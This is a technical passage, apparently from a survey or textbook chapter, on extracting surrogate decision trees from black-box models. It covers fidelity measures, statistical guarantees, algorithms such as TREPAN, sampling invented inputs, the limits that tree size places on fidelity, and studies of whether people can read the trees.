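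*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proves that the difference in fidelity between groups is more closely linked than overall fidelity to whether a surrogate preserves such a disparity. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures this difference in two ways. The maximum fidelity gap compares the average with the group furthest from it and is 18 points here. The mean fidelity gap compares the groups with each other and is 20 points. A gap does not always distort the disparity, though. If half of the tree's errors in group B had turned approvals into rejections, the errors would have cancelled out, leaving the group's approval rate at 40%. Comparing the approval rates directly is therefore useful as well.

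In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how closely a linear surrogate matched a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The network was trained on the middle 80% of homes by income. R² between surrogate and network was about 0.65 for those homes and for the highest-income tenth, but only 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth.

Mismatches can also be concentrated near the decision boundary, where f switches from one class to the other. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 places where its predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each, Burger fitted a local logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The mean squared difference between the network's and the local model's probabilities was 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen point and 0.044 beyond 0.7. The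 overall figure was still low, at 0.054, because only 4.3% of the test inputs were within 0.3 of the point. The surrogates' average skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall but only 0.26 near the point.

These surrogates were local and were not trees, but the same averaging applies to a global tree. This averaging matters in practice because an applicant whom f narrowly rejects is close to the boundary and has good reason to ask for an explanation.

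### Agreement on probabilities and on features

When f also returns probabilities, R² can separate trees that have the same fidelity. Take the loan black box and its probabilities of approval from the section on ID3, where anything above 0.5 means approval. Two small trees, each predicting the average probability in every leaf, compare like this over the eight possible applicants:

| Tests in the tree | Fidelity | R² | Applicant it gets wrong |
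|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then collateral | 7/8 | 0.91 | guarantor only (f: 0.55, T: 0.325) |
| Income, then guarantor | 7/8 | 0.64 | collateral only (f: 0.90, T: 0.50) |

Each tree misclassifies one applicant. The tree that uses collateral gets a borderline case wrong, while the one that uses the guarantor rejects an applicant to whom f gives a 0.90 probability of approval. R² can also overstate how well a tree matches f's decisions. If f returns 0.51 and the tree returns 0.49, R² barely changes, but the applicant gets the opposite decision.

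Other measures compare the two models' probabilities for all the classes. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The paper calls this distance fidelity and notes that lower fidelity is therefore better, so comparing scores from different papers takes some care.

All these measures compare outputs. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which concerns how the two models reach their decisions. The usual test of internal fidelity ranks the features by importance in each model and compares the rankings. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that compares feature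 attributions, numbers that divide a model's output among its features. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* proposes a simpler check, the overlap between the sets of features the two models use.

The result depends on how one measures importance. In the full loan tree, whether collateral or the guarantor comes second depends on an alphabetical tie-break. A common importance score adds up the entropy that each feature removes, weighted by the share of inputs that reach its test. Whichever of the two features comes second scores 0.156, and the other scores 0.25. An attribution method that uses only the models' outputs would treat both versions of the tree identically, so it is the better choice for this comparison.

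Rankings can change a good deal while output agreement stays the same. In another of Burger's experiments, local linear surrogates explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data. Shuffling feature values within the sampled neighbourhood changed the most important feature for 16% to 20% of them. Simply drawing the sample again changed it for 8%. The squared disagreement with the forest on held-out neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout. (Whether matching attributions would show that two models share their reasons is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

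### Fidelity and accuracy

If T gives an input the wrong class, then either f is wrong there as well or T and f disagree. T's error rate is therefore at most f's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which means that

accuracy of T ≥ fidelity of T + accuracy of f − 1

as long as all three figures refer to the same inputs. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, extracted trees from neural networks on 25 datasets with two classes each. On average, the networks had an accuracy of 0.806 and the trees a fidelity of 0.883, so the trees' average accuracy had to be at least 0.689. It was 0.779.

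With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The trees and networks disagreed on 11.7% of cases, and the trees were 2.7 points less accurate, so only the network was right on 7.2% of cases and only the tree on 4.5%. In that 4.5%, f made mistakes that the tree did not copy. Copying them would raise the tree's fidelity and lower its accuracy by the same amount, just as the loan tree reaches full fidelity by approving the applicant with a worthless guarantor.

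The inequality applies to shares of inputs, not to R². In Eshbaugh's experiment on medical insurance costs, a neural network reached an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear surrogate reached 0.92 on the network's predictions. The same subtraction would put the surrogate's R² on the true costs at 0.79 or higher, but it was only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the true costs reached 0.78. The surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part accounted for much of the network's advantage.

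High fidelity also does not show that f is accurate. In the house-price experiment, the surrogate agreed with the network about equally well for middle-income and high-income homes. The surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's for middle-income homes (0.718 against 0.519) and smaller for high-income ones (0.841 against 0.927). The network's training data included no high-income homes and it predicted their prices poorly, so departing from its predictions made the surrogate more accurate for those homes.

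### Guarantees for extracted trees

Ozaki and colleagues use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to guarantee fidelity from the training data alone. A tree whose fidelity is below 1 − ε has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^m of matching f on all m random inputs. If there are H possible trees, the chance that any tree with such low fidelity matches f on all the inputs is at most H(1 − ε)^m. With enough inputs this bound becomes small, so a tree that matches f on all of them probably has fidelity of at least 1 − ε. They extend the argument to trees with up to k training errors. They assume that f itself is among the possible trees, which ensures that a well-fitting one exists.

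They tested this on language models that fill in "he" or "she" in sentences giving a person's birth period, location and occupation. For ε = 0.2, 90% confidence, three tests and no errors, they put the number of possible trees at 3²², about 31 billion, and calculated that 124 sentences were enough. 0.8¹²⁴ × 31 billion is about 0.03, below the permitted 0.1. For 18 tests and up to 15 errors, they needed 546 sentences. The most common rule in the extracted trees was that nurses are "she".

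A separate test needs far fewer sentences than the PAC guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38 fresh sentences are enough for the same margin and confidence, because the bound covers one finished tree instead of billions. In this case there were only 360 possible sentences, so running the model on all of them would have given the exact fidelity for equally likely sentences. The PAC guarantee is more useful when the feature space is large and no inputs can be set aside for testing.

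Fidelity can be estimated separately for each leaf. If f approved 19 of the 20 training inputs in a leaf, the obvious estimate is 95%. This tends to be too high, because the learner chose its tests to make the leaves pure on those inputs. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl found that such estimates exceeded the actual fidelity by six percentage points on average and by 19 on their worst dataset.

Venn-Abers prediction corrects the tree's estimates by setting aside part of the data, here a third, for calibration. It adds each new input to the calibration data twice, once with each class that f might give it, and each time fits a curve that never falls, relating the tree's estimates to f's actual outputs. The two curves give the ends of an interval. On average across the 25 datasets, the intervals ran from 0.865 to 0.905 and the actual fidelity was 0.882. On every dataset, the actual fidelity lay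 inside that dataset's average interval.

In a drug-discovery example, they applied the method to a network with 91,456 parameters that predicted whether a molecule inhibits a certain enzyme. One leaf, for molecules with a low value on a standard solubility measure, had an interval from 0.961 to 1. Another had an interval from 0.451 to 0.656, so a chemist should not use that leaf to explain the network. *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2022) uses a related technique to compare explanation methods by the uncertainty of their rules.

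Conformal prediction lets the user set the level of agreement with the black box in advance. *Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (Johansson, König and colleagues, 2014) applies it to classification. *Rule extraction with guarantees from regression models* (2022) extends the approach to trees that predict numbers, adding an interval to each leaf.

In its simplest form, the method works as follows for a guarantee of 90%:

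1. Set aside 99 inputs that played no part in training the tree.
2. Run f and T on each and record the absolute difference between their outputs.
3. Sort the differences and take the 90th smallest, d.
4. For any new input, report the interval from T(x) − d to T(x) + d.

If the new input comes from the same source as the other 99, its difference is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case f's output lies in the interval. If step 2 uses true values instead of f's outputs, the guarantee is of accuracy rather than fidelity.

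The guarantee does not improve the tree. If the tree's outputs differ greatly from f's, the intervals become so wide that they exclude very little. In classification, a set of several classes corresponds to a wide interval. If the set for an applicant contains both "approve" and "reject", it is certain to include f's answer but gives no information about which one it is. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies the same idea to images. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method looks for an explanation that is enough to reproduce the classifier's output at that level.

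A 90% conformal guarantee is also an average over the distribution, so it can hold even if the rate is only 60% in a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, as long as it is about 93% in the rest. An auditor can calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs its own fresh inputs. Plain fidelity estimates have the same requirement, and estimating fidelity to within 0.02 at 95% confidence in each of ten groups takes about 46,000 queries in total.

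## How the choice of inputs changes the tree

The most convenient inputs for a surrogate tree are those in f's training data. State and colleagues, for example, fit a tree of at most three levels to a neural network's outputs on its training inputs. This takes a few lines of code. But if the network classifies every training input correctly, its outputs are the true labels, and the learner builds the same tree it would have built without the network. The data used to fit the tree then don't include anything the network does differently on new inputs.

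With a fixed table, fewer inputs also reach each node as the tree grows. Craven and Shavlik trained on nine tenths of their 303 heart patients at a time, or about 273. After four tests that each halve the group, about 17 patients are left for selecting the next test. With so few inputs, a useless feature can easily look good. Suppose eight inputs reach a node, four of each class, and the data contain 57 yes-or-no features that f ignores and whose values are like coin tosses. Each feature has a 2/2⁸, or 1 in 128, chance of separating the classes perfectly, so the chance that at least one does is 36%. With twenty inputs, ten of each class, that chance falls to about 1 in 9,200.

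A surrogate learner can make up the shortage, since f can label any input, including an invented one.

### TREPAN

TREPAN, the algorithm behind Craven and Shavlik's results on heart patients, uses invented inputs to keep every node well supplied. It works as follows.

1. Run the network on its training examples and replace their labels with its outputs.
2. Estimate from the training examples how often each feature takes each value.
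3. If fewer than 1,000 examples are available at the root, invent enough inputs to reach that number and run the network on them.
4. Following best-first growth, take the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there.
5. Choose a test for it, using the real and the invented inputs together.
6. Pass the real examples down the branches. Top up each branch to 1,000 with new inputs that satisfy every test on its path.
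7. Close a branch if it almost certainly contains a single class. Otherwise, add it to the list of leaves that can still grow.
8. Return to step 4 until no leaf can grow or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

Sampling under the path's constraints is simple when each test concerns one feature. In the loan example, an input for the branch with an income but no collateral must have a = 1 and b = 0, so TREPAN only has to draw c, which records whether the applicant has a guarantor. If 30% of real applicants have one, about 30% of the invented applicants will too. For a numerical feature, TREPAN places a narrow bell curve on each value in the training data, averages the curves and draws from the result, within the range the path allows.

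TREPAN's tests can take the same m-of-n form as Towell and Shavlik's rules, which require at least m of n listed conditions to hold. The search starts from the best test on a single feature and tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. On the loan branch a = 1, a test on b gains 0.311 bits. Adding c gives the test "at least one of b and c", which separates the classes perfectly and gains the full 0.811 bits. The loan tree then needs two tests instead of three.

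These tests make sampling harder, because an input can satisfy them in several ways. In the solution Craven describes, the procedure picks one of the conditions at random, with more probable conditions more likely to be picked, makes it true, and repeats until enough of them hold. It then draws the remaining features as usual. This distorts the sample slightly. Suppose half of all applicants have collateral and, independently, half have a guarantor. A third of the applicants with at least one of these have both, but the procedure gives both to half of the applicants it generates.

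For step 7, TREPAN calculates how many inputs it has to see, all of one class, before it closes a branch:

n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

Here ε is the allowed share of exceptions and z depends on the required confidence. For ε = 5% and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and n is 52. The formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact calculation gives 59. A branch with 1,000 inputs of one class passes easily.

Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four datasets, which covered the heart patients, DNA promoters, protein-coding regions of DNA and the voting records of members of the US Congress.

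| Dataset | Examples | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 | Accuracy of TREPAN | Fidelity of TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The promoter trees' predictions also matched the true labels more often than they matched the network's predictions, so these trees are the weakest explanations of the four despite their respectable accuracy.

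The m-of-n tests cannot explain the whole advantage over C4.5. A learner called ID2-of-3, which uses such tests but trains on the true labels, reached only 74.6% on the heart data and 83.5% on promoters. Craven's thesis tests the parts of TREPAN by removing one at a time, on these four datasets and two more. Removing best-first growth made little difference on any dataset. Removing invented inputs clearly lowered fidelity for heart disease, promoters and a pronunciation task called NETtalk. On the first two, larger trees were then often less faithful than smaller ones, as one would expect if the lower tests were fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Invented inputs made little difference on the voting data or on protein coding, where the 20,000 real examples were probably enough. On the telephone-fault data, the trees were considerably better without invented inputs, for reasons discussed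 below.

### Born-again trees and sampling inside a node

Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed a simpler use of invented inputs in 1996. They used an ensemble of trees to create a new dataset and trained a single "born-again" tree on it, which came close to the ensemble's accuracy. (Vidal and colleagues' exact method for random forests borrows the name but does no sampling.)

The learner for born-again trees uses rejection sampling. It draws inputs from the whole distribution, and a node can use only those that satisfy all the tests above it. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, the learner needs about a million draws to get 1,000 inputs for that node. Deep nodes therefore still run short of inputs, though later than with a fixed table.

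Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani avoid this waste in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They first fit a Gaussian mixture to the training inputs. This model treats the data as a blend of several groups, each with its own bell curve for every feature. To generate an input for a node, their algorithm calculates how much of each group satisfies the tests on the path to that node, then picks a group with probability proportional to that amount. It draws each feature from that group's bell curve, cut off at the path's limits.

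Suppose applicants fall into two groups of equal size, with average incomes of 20 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in each. Suppose also that a node requires an income above 40. In the poorer group, 2.3% of applicants qualify, compared with 84.1% in the richer one. The algorithm therefore draws from the richer group 97.4% of the time, and every draw is usable.

Bastani and colleagues also prove that the extracted tree converges to a fixed tree, T*, as the number of samples per node grows. T* is the tree that the greedy learner would build with unlimited samples from the fitted distribution P, labelled by f. For any ε and δ above zero, some number of samples per node is enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs from P. The proof assumes that P has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded region, that all trees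 are complete to a fixed depth and that no two tests tie for best at any node.

T* is only the best tree that the greedy method can build at a given size. More samples remove random variation from the extracted tree, but the tree converges to T* even if T* is a poor match for f. The theorem also gives no formula for n, so a user cannot tell from it whether 1,000 samples are enough.

The trees were more faithful than CART's on all twelve combinations of dataset and black box in the main comparison. Six of the twelve involve ordinary classification, with fidelity measured by F1.

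| Dataset | Cases | Black box | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

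The largest gain is on the smallest dataset, where CART has the fewest cases to learn from, but it is also the least certain. If the test set holds 30% of the cases, as it did in the diabetes experiment, it contains 29 patients, and one patient changes the share of matches by over three percentage points. The figures are medians over 20 random divisions of the data, which reduces the effect of chance, but all 20 reuse the same 97 patients. Most of the other gains are about three points or less. On the diabetes data, with 404 training patients and 384 features, the new trees beat both CART and born-again trees at every size tested.

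### Inputs that cannot occur

TREPAN draws each feature of an invented input separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. Suppose half of all applicants own a home and a quarter have a mortgage, always on a home they own. Independent draws give one invented applicant in eight a mortgage but no home. Suppose also that f approves everyone with a steady income, except that it rejects applicants with this impossible combination, which was absent from its training data. For real applicants, one test on income reproduces f exactly. But the invented inputs include rejected applicants with a steady income, so the learner adds a test on the mortgage and then one on the home. These two tests never change the result for a real applicant, and a reader might well conclude from them that f penalises mortgages.

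The problem grows quickly with the number of related features. If the data contain five pairs of yes-or-no features that always match, and yes and no are equally common, drawing each feature independently produces a possible input only 1 time in 32.

Craven attributes the poor result on the telephone faults to many known dependencies among the features, which made the invented inputs misleading. Drawing inputs uniformly from the feature space was even worse. On the telephone data, it led TREPAN to use its tests on regions with hardly any real cases, and fidelity on real cases dropped dramatically.

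TREPAN includes a refinement meant to reduce this problem. At each new node, it compares the training examples that reach the node with those further up the tree and re-estimates the feature frequencies if they differ significantly. In the example, everyone who reaches the branch "has a mortgage" owns a home, so with enough examples TREPAN would stop generating people with a mortgage but no home on that branch. It would then no longer add the useless home test, though the mortgage test would already be in the tree. In Craven's experiments, however, trees grown with and without this refinement were almost equally faithful.

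A Gaussian mixture can capture some dependencies, because two features may both be high in one group and low in another, but it too treats features as independent within each group. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) stay closer to the data by taking a real case that reached the node, adding a little random noise to its numbers and occasionally switching a category to a neighbouring one. Noise can still break hard constraints, as it did in Burger's census experiment, which produced negative capital gains.

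Real inputs without labels are better where possible. Craven points out that molecular biologists have far more DNA sequences than they can classify and that a robot can record its sensor readings all day. A simulator can also supply inputs. Craven ran a lift-control network through 30 simulated hours of downward traffic and recorded 16,623 situations with the network's decision in each. A tree with only four tests agreed with the network on 89.4% of new situations with the same traffic. It agreed on 90.8% when some passengers were going up and on 91.9% when twice as many were, so in this case agreement did not fall under conditions missing from the tree's training data.

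Uniform sampling is still a reasonable choice when the tree should be equally faithful everywhere, for example to find out how f treats unusual inputs. However, it can produce branches that contain few or no real records, as Lu and Lee (2025) show in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. They fitted a tree to a support vector machine, another kind of opaque model, that predicted house prices from 506 records in Boston. Two of the main tests each had a branch that contained no real houses. A similar tree for a random forest implied that buyers could get a large house cheaply in a poorer area, but that branch covered only six houses, or 1.2% of the records. Lu and Lee therefore print the share of real data next to every node, which takes no extra effort and lets the reader ignore such branches.

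### Two samples, two trees

Because the inputs are random, two runs of the same algorithm on the same f can produce different trees. If the root test changes, everything below it usually changes too.

To measure this, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their diabetes forest and compared each pair node by node. They counted two nodes as equal if both tested the same feature at the same threshold.

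| Samples per node | Matching nodes, sampling inside the node | Matching nodes, born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Drawing ten times as many samples barely improved the born-again trees, because few of the extra inputs reach the deeper nodes. Even with the better method and 20,000 samples per node, a third of the nodes differed between runs.

How many samples a stable test requires depends mainly on how close the runner-up is. Zhou and colleagues compare the two best candidates by the difference Δ in the Gini impurity they leave. With n samples, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures how much the individual inputs vary. A second sample would have an error of its own, so two independent estimates of Δ differ with a standard error of σ√(2/n). The same test will win again with a probability of about 1 − α if

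n ≥ 2z²σ²/Δ²

where z is 1.28 for α = 10%. If σ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.01, this comes to about 8,200 samples. If Δ is 0.001, it comes to 820,000. With more than two candidates, Zhou and colleagues add up the probabilities that each of the others would win, and keep drawing inputs until the sum is small enough or the sample reaches a preset limit.

To test this, they approximated one random forest with five features 100 times, using trees of five levels. The trees varied in structure when the limit was 10,000 or 100,000 samples per node, but all 100 were the same when it was a million. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs whichever limit applied, so measuring fidelity would not have shown that the structure depended partly on chance. If a black box takes a tenth of a second per input, a million queries for a single node take 28 hours.

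Zhou and colleagues then studied a depression screening questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 patients. Using up to 500,000 invented patients per test, they got the same tree in 86 of 100 runs. It uses at most five questions and gives the same answer as the forest about 90% of the time. Another run might have chosen other questions. That hardly matters if the tree is meant to replace the questionnaire, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal if the tree is supposed to show how the forest works.

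They kept the forest fixed. A forest trained on other patients might lead to a different tree, but they did not measure how different. They used the variation between the forest's trees to test whether its outputs within a leaf differ by more than chance variation in its training data would explain. If the outputs do not, there is no reason to split the leaf further. In the depression data, the tree reached its depth limit before the differences became that small, so five questions did not capture everything the forest had learned.

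Lu and Lee prove that a single test converges under three assumptions: there is one best test, the inputs are uniformly distributed, and the learner searches greedily. As n grows, the chosen threshold then approaches the best one, with an error proportional to 1/n. They also give an approximate 95% confidence interval for a feature that ranges from a to b:

chosen threshold ± 3(b − a) / (2(n − 1))

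For incomes between 0 and 100 and 1,001 samples, the margin is 0.15. The formula is based on the gaps between samples. The chance that no sample lies within a distance d of the best threshold is (1 − 2d/(b − a))^(n−1), which is about e⁻³, or 5%, when d is the margin. In a simulation where f depended on one feature and switched at one point, the interval contained that point about 95% of the time once n reached 500. If f also depends on other features, their random values make the best threshold harder to locate, and an interval that only accounts for gaps is probably too narrow.

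The formula applies to the position of the threshold once the learner has chosen a feature. The choice of feature is often less certain, so Lu and Lee report the stability of each separately. At each node, their algorithm draws a fresh sample about 100 times, finds the best test each time and keeps the most common result. The share of runs that chose each feature measures how stable that choice is, and the spread of the thresholds measures how stable the position is. The algorithm fixes each test this way before moving down the tree, because a small shift in a threshold near the root changes the inputs for every node below it. In a simulation with nine tests, eight used the same feature in every run and the ninth used the same feature in 97% of runs.

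This repetition takes a lot of computation, so Lu and Lee use it only for the top part of the tree, which people read, and grow the rest in the ordinary way. They consider uniform sampling practical for fewer than about 20 continuous features.

More sampling cannot settle an exact tie, such as the one between collateral and guarantors in the loan example. On the branch a = 1, each scores higher in about half of all random samples, however large the samples are. Lu and Lee regard ties as rare and harmless because the two tests are equally good. Ties don't harm the tree's predictions, but the order of the tests can still mislead a reader. Reporting that the runs split evenly between the two would prevent this.

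### Choosing queries deliberately

The methods described so far draw inputs at random within a node. *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah and Morik, 2020) instead builds the training set in rounds, using f's predictions so far to choose which inputs to add next. The method needs only f's outputs.

Some services return a counterfactual as well as a class. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that f classifies differently, such as "you would have been approved with a guarantor". If a service always returns the nearest counterfactual, then f must give every closer input the same class as the original, whereas an ordinary query reveals the class of only one input. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents TRA, an algorithm that uses counterfactuals to copy tree-based models. On two datasets, Adult and COMPAS, TRA reached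 perfect fidelity to decision trees with fewer queries than three rival methods. For ensembles of trees, it was the only one of the four that could certify that its copy matched the original on every input. An auditor could use the same approach, but only if f is made of trees and the service supplies counterfactuals.

Generative models offer a way to invent more realistic inputs. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, use them to distil tabular foundation models, which are large networks that classify the rows of a new table after seeing some labelled rows as examples. They discard any labels that the generator produces and use its rows only as places to query the network. Their analysis shows what extra queries can achieve. With M generated rows, part of the bound on the student's error is

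B · TV(P, Q) + 2C/√M

where B and C are constants and TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the real inputs P and the generated ones Q, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A hundred times as many queries make the second term ten times smaller. They do nothing to the first, which depends only on how realistic the generator is.

The experiments fit this pattern. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On tasks with two classes, increasing the generated rows from one to ten times the number of real rows raised AUC by 0.98 percentage points. Increasing them from ten to forty times added only 0.29. The choice of generator also mattered. With two of the three networks, the simplest generator often did worse than using no generated rows, even when it supplied a great many.

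After training on generated rows, Qin and colleagues train again on real rows. LightGBM, a program that adds up many small trees, needed this second stage with one of the networks. Trained only on that network's outputs for generated rows, its AUC was 2.57 points lower than when it was trained on the true labels. After the second stage, its AUC was 1.32 points higher. But the second stage mixes the true labels with the network's outputs, which a surrogate tree should not do, and AUC here measures agreement with the true labels. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to finish training on real inputs labelled only by f.

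Another option is to keep the real inputs and vary the labels. *MotherTree* (2026) includes a baseline that draws each training label at random according to a foundation model's predicted probabilities, then adds these rows to the original data. In the loan example, f gives an applicant with an income and a guarantor but no collateral a 0.55 probability of approval. A randomly drawn label would be "reject" 45% of the time, although f approves the applicant. Many draws per applicant would show how confident f is, but fitting the tree directly to the probabilities provides the same information without the noise.

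## How tree size limits fidelity and readability

Vidal and Ferry point out that exact solvers can take f's outputs as labels and search for the most faithful tree within a size limit. For some black boxes, even that tree matches f poorly, and better inputs cannot fix this.

### Functions that need large trees

Parity is the extreme case. An input is approved when an odd number of its features equal 1, so changing any feature reverses the class. A tree that matches f everywhere therefore has to test all n Boolean features on every path, which gives it 2ⁿ leaves.

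Accepting some errors does not allow a much smaller tree. A leaf reached after n tests, one for each feature, receives a single input and can classify it correctly. A leaf reached after fewer tests has at least one untested feature, so it is correct for only half of the possible inputs that reach it. If all inputs are equally likely, a tree with L leaves has a fidelity of at most 1/2 + L/2^(n+1). For twenty features and 1,000 leaves, this limit is 50.05%.

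Few real classifiers compute parity, but many weigh several pieces of evidence, and a tree can need many tests to reproduce this too. Suppose f approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions. If the first condition holds, the tree must still check whether at least one of the others does. If the first fails, the tree must check whether both of the others hold. Each check takes two more tests, so the tree has five in total, whichever condition comes first. A single 2-of-3 test, of the kind TREPAN uses, could replace all five.

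The number of leaves a tree needs to match f exactly can grow much faster than the number of conditions in f. When f takes a majority vote over n conditions, with n odd, a path can stop only once (n + 1)/2 of them have come out the same way. The tree therefore needs 20 leaves for five conditions and 924 for eleven.

Trees also have to repeat tests. *Exploring the Decision Forest* considers a function of five features that is true when X, Y and Z all equal 1 or when A and B both do. The smallest tree for it has eight tests. It can test A and B first, but must then test X, Y and Z in two places, under A = 0 and under A = 1 with B = 0. In the paper's experiment, every tree that fits 31 of the 32 possible inputs was tried on the remaining one. A tree with fewer than eight tests cannot match the function everywhere, so one that fits the 31 must get the last input wrong. Slightly larger trees made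 fewer errors. The smallest tree that fits D is therefore not always the most faithful, although it was for the simpler functions in the paper.

With numerical features, the trouble starts as soon as f compares two of them. Suppose f approves applicants whose income x₁ exceeds their expenses x₂. Both run from 0 to 1, and all points in this unit square are equally likely. The boundary between approval and rejection is the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but tests on single features can only cut the square vertically or horizontally. A tree can approximate the diagonal like this:

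1. Divide the square into k vertical strips of width 1/k.
2. Within each strip, the diagonal climbs by 1/k. Cut the strip horizontally halfway up this climb, approve below the cut and reject above it.
3. The tree is now wrong in two triangles per strip. Each has two sides of length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²).

The tree has 2k leaves, and the 2k triangles add up to an error of 1/(4k), so the tree needs 10 leaves to reach 95% fidelity, 50 to reach 99% and 500 to reach 99.9%.

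No other tree with L leaves and single-feature tests has a lower error. Each leaf is a rectangle that predicts one class. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a width a, the leaf contains the a-by-a square around that stretch, and its prediction is wrong on half of the square. The leaf's error is therefore at least a²/2. The widths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when all L widths are equal. It is then 1/(2L), which is the error of the strips. A tree that could test "x₁ > x₂" would need one test and make no errors.

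### Fidelity at different sizes

Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, fitted trees of increasing depth to three credit-risk classifiers, using a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. The classifiers were nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common class among the most similar training cases; linear discriminant analysis, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold; and a neural network. The table gives each tree's fidelity and, in brackets, its number of nodes including leaves.

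| Black box | Depth 6 | Depth 8 | Depth 10 | Depth at which fidelity reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 94.0% (111) | 97.6% (235) | 99.6% (337) | 12 (353) |
| Linear discriminant | 95.4% (113) | 98.8% (221) | 99.8% (259) | 13 (271) |
| Neural network | 94.2% (101) | 97.7% (203) | 99.3% (291) | 14 (325) |

Just under half of these nodes are tests, so the trees of depth 6 have 50 to 56 tests. Gaining the last five or six percentage points of fidelity takes another 79 to 121. The linear discriminant resembles the diagonal example. A person could read it as a list of weights, but the tree that copies it has 135 tests.

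These figures probably overstate the trees' fidelity, because a learner can always reach 100% on D and Di Castro and Bertini do not say whether they measured fidelity on new inputs. The size needed also depends heavily on the data. Across several black boxes, reaching maximum fidelity took an average of 13 nodes on a dataset of iris flowers, 32 on a cancer dataset and 319 on a demographic one. In the two-feature toy problem that Poyiadzi and colleagues used, a tree with seven leaves agreed with f on 92% of the grid points.

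A surrogate tree's fidelity also depends on the complexity of the black box. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested this for local surrogates by adding hidden layers to a neural network and measuring how closely local trees matched it. LIME, a popular way of fitting local surrogates, makes random changes to one input and gives more weight to the altered versions that stay close to the original. The trees' R² levelled off or fell once the network had two or three hidden layers. Local linear models had a lower R², often below 0.2 from three layers on. For a network with four hidden layers, the local trees' average R² ranged from 0.40 on a wine dataset to 0.89 on Californian house prices.

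A global tree for the same network could have a higher or lower R², because the network's outputs usually vary less around one input than across a whole dataset.

### Whether people can read the trees

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues tested an extracted tree on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students saw two explanations of a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, a 31-node tree and a shorter list of rules that is read from the top until one applies. They answered five questions about each explanation, such as whether the model rates otherwise healthy patients over 50 as high risk, or which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target.

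Overall, the students answered more accurately with the tree, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). One question required them to notice that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients who take arthritis medication. 65% got it right with the list, while 91% got the corresponding question right with the tree. In a second part, which compared a 15-node tree with a set of rules for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the difference was not significant.

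Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the answers that were correct according to each explanation were true of the forest. They could check this for four diabetes questions, and the tree's answer was true for all four and the rule list's for three. But the experiment compared a tree with a rule list, so it didn't test the effect of tree size. The two explanations also differed in content, and all the students could read program code, so the result is weak evidence of how well a patient or a loan applicant would understand either format.

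Cutting a tree down to its first few tests may remove a useful subtree, such as one in the diabetes tree. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, this subtree gave a low risk to anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. None of the features in this subtree were among the forest's 40 most influential.

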